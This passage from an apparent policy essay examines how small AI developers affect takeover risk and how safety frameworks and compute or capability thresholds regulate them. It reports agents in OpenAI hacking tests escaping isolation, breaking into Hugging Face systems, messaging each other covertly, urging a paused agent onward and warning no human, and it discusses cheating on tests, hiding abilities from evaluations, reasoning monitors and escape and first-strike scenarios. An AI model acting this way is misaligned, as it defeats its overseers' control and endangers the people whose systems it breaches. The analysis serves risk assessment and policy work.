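The main documented case of agents acting outside their developer's control involves a leading laboratory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models that were supposed to be isolated from the internet gained access to it during tests of their hacking skills in July 2026. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test problems. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI was running with fewer safeguards than it uses for its products, was responsible for most of this.

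Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages. They divided up the work, shared discoveries and asked for help. Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began looking for access useful to the group.

The evidence is mixed on whether defenders can contain such agents. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports OpenAI's account that Hugging Face's security team and Hugging Face's own AI agents detected and stopped the activity on the company's systems. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 for part of its analysis, which suggests that a defender without the best models can still respond. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender".

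But the agents had already obtained credentials and some private data, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's systems until 19 July. OpenAI could then stop them by ending the tests, because they were running on its computers. Nobody could have stopped agents spread across stolen machines this way.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to intervene. One of its teams noticed some of the unauthorized communication and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. Two weeks later the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. Few organisations have stronger AI than OpenAI, but its staff did not see how serious the warning was.

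Some experts think that "rogue" is the wrong word for what happened. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, as saying that the agent did what its developers had asked and cheated to do it. He seems right about the motive, since the agents were trying to pass a test and nothing suggests that they planned to gain power or survive. An agent that aims only to pass a test might have no reason to continue afterward. The incident is better evidence that agents can get past a laboratory's controls than that they would try to stay free.

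It also provides little direct evidence about small developers, since none was involved. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A small developer running such a model would probably have less monitoring than OpenAI did, and fewer people to investigate an alert.

### When a lead protects people

Stronger systems can protect people from an escaped one if four conditions hold:

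- The stronger systems are aligned.
- People use them for defence and act on what they find.
- The escaped system has no cheap first strike that people cannot reverse.
- The escaped system cannot recruit the stronger ones.

These conditions follow from the argument about shares of influence. People control 99 per cent of the resources in that example only if their AI works for them, so it must be aligned and must stay on their side when another AI tries to win it over. They can match the escaped system's methods only if they use their AI for defence. They have time to do so only if the escaped system cannot end the contest with one move.

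The need for permission limits how people can use AI for defence. An escaped system can break the law whenever that helps, while the people who run a defensive system are liable for what it does. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares the powers different defenders would have. A security company can protect its clients' computers but has few rights elsewhere. Police have wider powers, but only inside their own country and once somebody has broken a law. An army or a secret service can act abroad but risks starting a conflict.

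Small developers make this harder, because a developer may not believe its system is dangerous and may refuse to let anyone stop it. Defenders have some legal advantages, such as public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. New laws could give them more power, though that power might threaten people's freedom.

The condition about a first strike is hardest to satisfy in biology. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states the general problem as a "single domain theorem": if the attacker can win in one field, and that win is sufficient for takeover, success in all the other fields does not help the defenders. An escaped system that could produce a sufficiently deadly pathogen would not need to match anyone's economic power or hacking skill. A system that wants lasting power has some reason to avoid an attack that would also destroy the power stations and factories it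 relies on, but that reason would weaken if the system thought it was about to lose anyway.

A large lead might even provoke an early attack. If an escaped system expects the defenders to find and delete it, it may attack with a 1 per cent chance of success rather than wait. A system may also attack because it has misjudged its chances. Most such attempts would presumably fail and warn people while the systems involved were still weak, which is somewhat reassuring as long as a failed attempt does only limited damage.

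The Hugging Face incident is discouraging evidence about whether AI agents resist recruitment by other agents. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from other agents among the patterns that contributed to the incident. One agent recognized that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Within six minutes, another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it did. About 700 of the 1,206 agents with available data took part in the attack, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous explainer that draws on the investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found no evidence that any of them tried to warn a human. Some agents refused to join, and a few worked against the others, for example by blocking the transfer of private data.

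These agents were mostly copies of one model working on similar problems, so they may have been unusually easy to recruit. A small developer's system would have to persuade different models, which laboratories had trained to distrust outsiders. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. A weaker system might still succeed by fooling a stronger one about who sent a request or why. It could also send the same message to thousands of agents until one complied.

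Even if all the strongest systems were aligned, they could fail to protect people because defenders might lack permission to act or be too slow. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* therefore concludes that an existential threat might remain even after researchers solved the technical problem of alignment. The balance between offense and defense at that level of ability is too uncertain to say how likely this is.

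### When the defenders' systems have the same fault

In the scenario so far, the small developer's system is misaligned and the leaders' systems are not. There is reason to expect this difference, because leading laboratories employ alignment researchers, test their models at length and monitor many of them in use. A small developer in a hurry might do none of these things, and could remove the safeguards from someone else's model.

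But large and small developers use similar training methods. If those methods caused the small developer's system to become misaligned, the defenders' systems may be misaligned too. The small developer's system could also inherit misalignment directly from a defender's system, since many small developers start from a leading laboratory's published model or train on its answers.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that frontier methods produce bad behaviour. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. The article attributes this to training that rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem. In its investigation of the break-in, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed for hidden files and the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the research model. The training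 rewarded some of this behaviour. Unauthorized communication between agents also became more common during the run.

Cheating on tests is much less serious than wanting to take over, but it shows that the best-funded developers cannot yet reliably give their systems the aims they intend, and may not notice a failure until something has gone wrong.

Safeguards outside the model can help a lot. When OpenAI later tested the models with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure sometimes fell more than a hundredfold. If one agent in a hundred would break in without these safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in ten thousand. A laboratory that ran 10,000 agents would still have a 63 per cent chance of at least one break-in, if the agents behaved independently.

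A misaligned system from a small developer would be evidence that the defenders' stronger systems are misaligned too. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that standard training makes every advanced system misaligned, and that otherwise a small developer has a 5 per cent chance of producing a misaligned system through its own mistakes. If its system is misaligned, the chance that standard training misaligns every advanced system rises from 10 to 69 per cent. If small developers are so careless that their own mistakes would cause misalignment half the time, it rises only to 18 per cent. People would therefore need to find out why the system was misaligned before relying on stronger ones to deal with it.

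If training methods cause the misalignment, frontier systems are the larger danger. A leading laboratory's systems are more capable, run in greater numbers and already have access to the laboratory's computers. They also reach any dangerous level of ability first. The lead that was supposed to protect people would then belong to the misaligned systems. Open-weight models might help defenders, as Zuckerberg hopes, but only if they did not have the same fault.

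Defenders can depend less on the strongest AI systems by using other systems to check them. A system that monitors for suspicious behaviour can be weaker than the one it monitors, if it can see enough of what the stronger one is doing. OpenAI calculated that its current monitors, which read models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it had not applied monitors of this kind to the tests in question. This method works best inside the laboratory that runs the AI, because an outsider trying to catch an escaped system usually cannot read its reasoning.

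How much small developers add to the risk of a takeover therefore depends on how hard alignment is. If it takes few resources and the methods are public, most small developers will probably use them, and the leaders' aligned systems will have few misaligned ones to contain. If it is possible but takes many resources, or if the leaders keep the methods secret, they may have aligned systems while many small developers don't. Karnofsky's proposals address this case, in which the size of the leaders' advantage matters most. If nobody knows how to align a very capable system, the first catastrophe would more likely come from a leading laboratory, before any small developer had caught up.

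## Fixed limits and comparisons with rivals in company policies and law

Companies and governments have had to write rules without knowing how hard alignment will be or how well defenders will do. Each rule needs a trigger, a fact about a model that obliges its developer to act. The trigger may be fixed, such as a number of training operations or a particular ability, or it may depend on what other models can do. A small developer who reaches an ability three years after the leaders has the same duties they had if the trigger is the ability itself, but may have none if the trigger is a comparison with other models, because the ability is no longer unusual.

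### Safety frameworks that refer to rivals

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if they find one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks took rivals' models into account, so a company might weaken its safeguards if a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones.

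These companies look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Absolute risk is the total. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about their overall probability. However, the estimate depends on the baseline. A developer can compare its model with human performance, the models available in some earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's. The same model might add a lot of risk compared with 2023, a little compared with the developer's last release, and none compared with a rival's model that anyone can already download.

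These frameworks compare a model with whatever else an attacker could use, whereas the relative measure of danger compares the attacker's system with the defenders' systems. If a company publishes a model that scores 60 on some scale when a free model also scores 60, the marginal risk is close to zero whether the defenders' system scores 50 or 90. Unlike the absolute measure, both comparisons allow the danger attributed to a fixed ability to fall over time.

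The table gives the key words from four frameworks, as they stood in October 2025.

| Company | What the comparison affects | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether to lower its safeguards when another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones | "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" |
| OpenAI | Whether to adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" |
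| Google DeepMind | How strictly to guard a model's weights, if other models have weaker security | "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" |
| Meta | Whether a model reaches the "critical" threshold | "would not occur without this particular model" |

Microsoft and Amazon also consider how much a model adds to the tools people already have. Clauses that let a company loosen its restrictions became broader over time. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed this only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments, and a 2024 revision dropped that limit. Anthropic has reportedly replaced the policy again since October 2025.

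OpenAI attached the most conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to reduce it.

Meta's test is the most lenient toward latecomers. Once one model makes an attack possible, the attack no longer depends on any later model with the same ability, so a later model can't be critical. Two companies that published such models on the same day could each say that the attack would have happened without its model. Williams and colleagues compare this to a legal case in which a worker has jobs at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill without working at that mine, but some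 courts would still hold all five owners liable.

### What a company achieves by holding back alone

The case for these clauses is that refusing to release a model changes little if an equally capable one is already available. People who want to misuse AI will use the other model, while the careful company pays for safeguards and loses customers.

The argument for comparing a model with its rivals is most convincing for the security of the model's weights. A thief gains almost nothing by stealing weights when equally good ones are free to download, so a company might reasonably spend less on guarding them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding on security, but whether they can do so for other safeguards is less clear.

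For misuse, the argument requires that attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. Suppose a thousand people want to use AI for some attack, and 900 of them already use the rival's model. The other hundred haven't heard of it or can't run it, and the careful company's safeguards stop them. If the company removes those safeguards, the number of attackers with a capable model rises by about 11 per cent. The company can't observe either number, and it has a financial reason to assume that every attacker already uses the rival's model. An attacker may also get more help from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

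The argument is weaker still for accidents, because a rival's careless release does not reduce the harm from another developer's release. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. Risks from misalignment also add up. If each of two models has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control, releasing the second roughly doubles the total chance, and the two systems might also cooperate.

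A company also has to judge its rival's model correctly. Anthropic wasn't sure that its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold when it applied stricter protections to the model in 2025, and outsiders usually know less than the developer does. Rivals may exaggerate, or cite a flattering benchmark as Z.ai did with CyberGym. Open-weight models are easier to judge, since anyone can download and test them, but a closed model may have safeguards that outsiders can't see.

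Companies can each be right that their own release adds little risk, yet the releases together can add a lot. Suppose that ten releases each add 5 per cent to the risk left by the one before. After the tenth, the risk is about 63 per cent higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). The total increase goes unnoticed because the companies compare each release only with the one before. If they had measured every release against the risk before the first one and agreed to stop at a 20 per cent increase, the fourth release would have broken the limit.

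The decline could also be sudden, if one company drops its safeguards and the others follow to stay competitive. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival gives limited reassurance, because the least careful company determines the standard. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64 per cent of their simulated tests. Safeguards that failed half the time would still be more protective than GLM-5.3's. However, OpenAI would also have to show that weakening its safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

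Comparing a product with others can work if the others are the safer ones. European transport regulators use the principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. Under this principle, an AI developer would have to match the best safeguards on any model of similar ability.

Most small developers have published no framework, so none of this binds them. A small developer that copied Meta's test would almost never have to act, because it would reach each ability after someone else had released it. But if a small developer published a dangerous model without safeguards, every company with a rival clause would have grounds to weaken its own safeguards.

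### Limits on training compute

Lawmakers in Europe and California set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can calculate before a model is finished. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

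California's law, SB 53, sets the limit at 10^26 training operations. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

At the prices assumed earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $16 million. If the price performance of chips doubles every two years, a developer with $1 million will reach the European limit in eight years and the Californian one in nearly fifteen. Better algorithms could give it a dangerous ability much sooner.

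Suppose a dangerous ability takes slightly more than 10^26 operations to train this year. The table shows what happens if efficiency improves sixfold a year and chip prices stay the same.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost | Above California's limit | Above the EU's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | just over 10^26 | $160 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $27 million | No | Yes |
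| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4.5 million | No | No |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $750,000 | No | No |

The thresholds in both laws therefore cover the first developer to reach the ability but not the group that later reaches it with $750,000. The ability developers can get from a given amount of computation keeps rising, so a fixed limit on compute does not apply the absolute measure.

California's limit may already be too high to cover all the leaders' models, since Kaplan puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models below it. Anthropic would keep its general duties under the law if it has trained even one model above the limit, but a company that has never done so would have no such duties, however capable its models were.

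The European Commission can also designate a model that is below the limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. This might cover a model that matched the frontier with less compute. It is less suited to a small developer that reaches the same capabilities years later. Although the Act's limit is a fixed number, the Act defines the capabilities it is concerned with relatively, as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that reaches in 2029 what the leaders could do in 2026 would not match the most advanced models of 2029.

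Small developers who adapt someone else's model are even further from the limits. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $20 million. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less. The duties stay with the company that published the weights, which is sensible because that company decides whether to publish them. However, it can't do anything about the copies after publication.

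### How much harm small models can do

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), RAND researcher Prateek Puri examined what these limits miss. Puri collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models and looked at how large a model had to be to reach a given average score on six tests. The size needed to score 35 per cent had fallen about tenfold in a year.

He then estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of crime and manipulation, including disinformation, targeted phishing emails, voice-cloning fraud and faked images. To keep the scale realistic, he based each campaign on a real case, such as automated posting about the Brexit referendum, and assumed that the attacker used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten older Nvidia V100 chips, which could be bought second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total,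 would provide more computing power than even his highest estimates required.

Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models of this size can carry out the campaigns well enough. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them more useful. But other researchers found that a model with seven billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and small models have improved since. Qwen3.6-27B, the model in the self-replication experiment, is within his size limit.

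The harms in the study are serious for the victims but far smaller than the catastrophes in the argument from absolute capability, and criminals caused all of them before they had capable language models. The study is therefore good evidence that a compute limit leaves many harmful uses untouched, but weak evidence that small models can do catastrophic damage. Puri also measures the computation needed to run a model, whereas the EU and California count the operations used to train it. A model can need little computation to run after a training run that used a great deal, and the law would still cover its developer.

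### Lowering the limits or moving them with the frontier

Regulators can keep a given ability covered by lowering the limit as efficiency improves. The AI Act lets the Commission change the limit for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and better hardware. At the sixfold annual rate, a limit of 10^25 operations would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 4.6 × 10^22 after three. Training at that last level costs about $75,000, which many university departments and ordinary companies can afford.

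The limit would then cover many harmless models. Puri found a similar problem when he compared his harmful campaigns with five normal uses of AI: recognizing objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls, detecting spam and training recommendation systems. Each needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. His comparison applies most directly to controls on chips, where a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the legitimate work. Limits on training have the same problem with specialized models such as AlphaFold.

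A low limit would be easier to justify if it triggered only a quick, inexpensive test for dangerous abilities, with heavier duties for developers whose models failed. This would require a reliable test, and a developer could hide a dangerous ability by training the model to do badly on it. Regulators would also need to find thousands of small developers, many of them abroad.

The alternative is to tie the limit to the frontier. For example, a law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. California has taken a step in this direction by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions in its law so that they apply to models and developers at the frontier.

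Suppose the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 operations and this figure grows fourfold each year. A limit set at one-tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25 operations now and 8 × 10^26 in two years. A model trained with 10^26 operations would be covered today, but an identical one trained two years from now would be exempt.

A limit that rises over time keeps the number of developers with duties manageable and lets regulators concentrate on abilities that nobody has seen before. Most firms can ignore the rule, and the burden falls on companies that can afford it. But a small developer who reaches a dangerous ability late is always exempt, because the limit rises while the compute needed for that ability falls. After three years, the ability in the table would take 4.6 × 10^23 operations, and the limit would be about 7,000 times higher.

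A legal limit that rises with the leaders' compute makes sense if small developers trail the leaders by enough years for people to build defences. That may be enough time to fix a flaw in a browser that updates itself, but if the threat is a contagious pathogen without a vaccine, the law would stop applying while the danger remained. A moving limit also requires somebody to know how much compute the leaders use, which they often keep secret.

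### The US government and "Mythos-like" models

A rule can avoid the problems with compute by depending directly on what a model can do. The US government tried this in June 2026, after Anthropic showed how well Claude Mythos Preview could hack. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

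Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order also includes measures to improve defences, such as a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Agencies were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, since these institutions had probably benefited least from the head start provided by Project Glasswing.

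The government went much further ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another company had reported getting past Mythos's safeguards. An official said the model had to remain locked down until the government strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. The controls applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic cut off every customer to comply.

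The official's reason resembles the case for a head start, because the government treated the ability as dangerous in itself, but only until its defences improved. Yet the ban also took the model from people using it for defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered, and that approved organisations got Mythos 5 back only after a letter of 26 June. DW reports that the department lifted the remaining controls about three weeks after imposing them.

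On 25 June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cited a source who attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and said this was what happened "with models of that caliber". By 8 July, the government had lifted those limits too. Axios quoted a White House official who denied giving approval, saying that OpenAI had not needed any.

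"Mythos-like" is close to an absolute standard because it sets the threshold at the ability of one model at one time. If officials kept applying it, a small developer who reached that level in 2029 would be treated as OpenAI was. But officials did not apply it consistently even in June. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that month without controls, although it scored 85.6 per cent on the CyberGym benchmark, above Mythos 5's 83.8. Most good models do well on CyberGym, so the scores don't establish that the two were equally dangerous, but the government did not explain the difference in treatment.

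The export controls were also weak because they named two models rather than setting a level of capability. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, notes that the reported text did not cover successors or equivalents. Anthropic's foreign employees could in principle have lost access to Mythos 5 while using a stronger model. A small developer with an equivalent model would have been unaffected.

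### From "Mythos-like" to "state of the art"

The voluntary framework that followed in August moved away from a fixed capability limit. Axios reported that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either criterion. A model that was state of the art in June may not be by December, so a developer who matched it later would probably be exempt. Sources expected the framework to exclude, from the start, many companies with less advanced systems.

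The framework also excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. This is its largest gap where small developers are concerned, since downloading a model is their cheapest way to get a dangerous ability. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 within the month, which a voluntary agreement with American companies could hardly have prevented. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the Daily Signal, reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

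Small American developers also had trouble finding out whether the rule applied to them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the White House kept the rule's text, its thresholds and the list of trusted partners private. In September, companies still had no clear definition of a covered frontier model. One source told Axios that the government was basically telling developers they would know when they were making one. Staff at a leading laboratory may know, because they know where the frontier is, but a small firm that has fine-tuned an open-weight model and found it unexpectedly good at hacking is much less likely to.

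One argument for keeping the test itself secret is that developers could train their models to score just below a published threshold. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that laboratories might game benchmarks to avoid regulation. But a developer can't comply with a threshold it doesn't know about unless it asks the government to test its model, and a small developer may not realize that it should ask.

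People who favour the relative measure object to rules of this kind for a different reason. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, argued that restricting the most advanced American models would undermine the strategy of winning the AI race. If only the leaders have to wait, everyone else gains on them. AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leaders in hacking by four to seven months, so a 30-day delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. The delay does less harm if defenders have the model in the meantime, as the order intends.

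The think tank was concerned about models that companies use internally but have not announced. It estimated that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of the public frontier. It proposed that companies disclose any system that matches or exceeds their own best one on the government's test, whether or not they plan to release it. The government would then learn about the strongest systems sooner, which would help it plan defences. It would learn little more about small developers, because two of the proposal's three versions apply only to top companies and the third is voluntary.

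### Limits that rise when safeguards improve

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. These limits would stay fixed until safeguards improved, unlike a limit tied to the frontier, which rises whenever the leading developers train a larger model.

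OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objected that this misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figures for its Sonnet models showed that models can predict text equally well but differ in capability, so two models could be at the same perplexity limit while only one was dangerous.

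The proposal also has to deal with developers who catch up while the leaders wait at a limit. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute reaches the limit after about 2.6 years, and one that downloads a published model at that level reaches it immediately. A small developer that has not joined the agreement can then go past the limit without showing that it has any safeguards, although doing so would take more time or money.

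If the leaders have instead shown adequate safeguards and the limit has risen, a small developer can reach the old limit without breaking the new one. Whether this is safe depends on the safeguards. Repaired software and screening by companies that sell DNA also protect people from the small developer's model. But monitoring inside the leading laboratories and training models to refuse dangerous requests apply only to the leaders' own models, so the small developer's model will lack these safeguards unless the agreement requires them.
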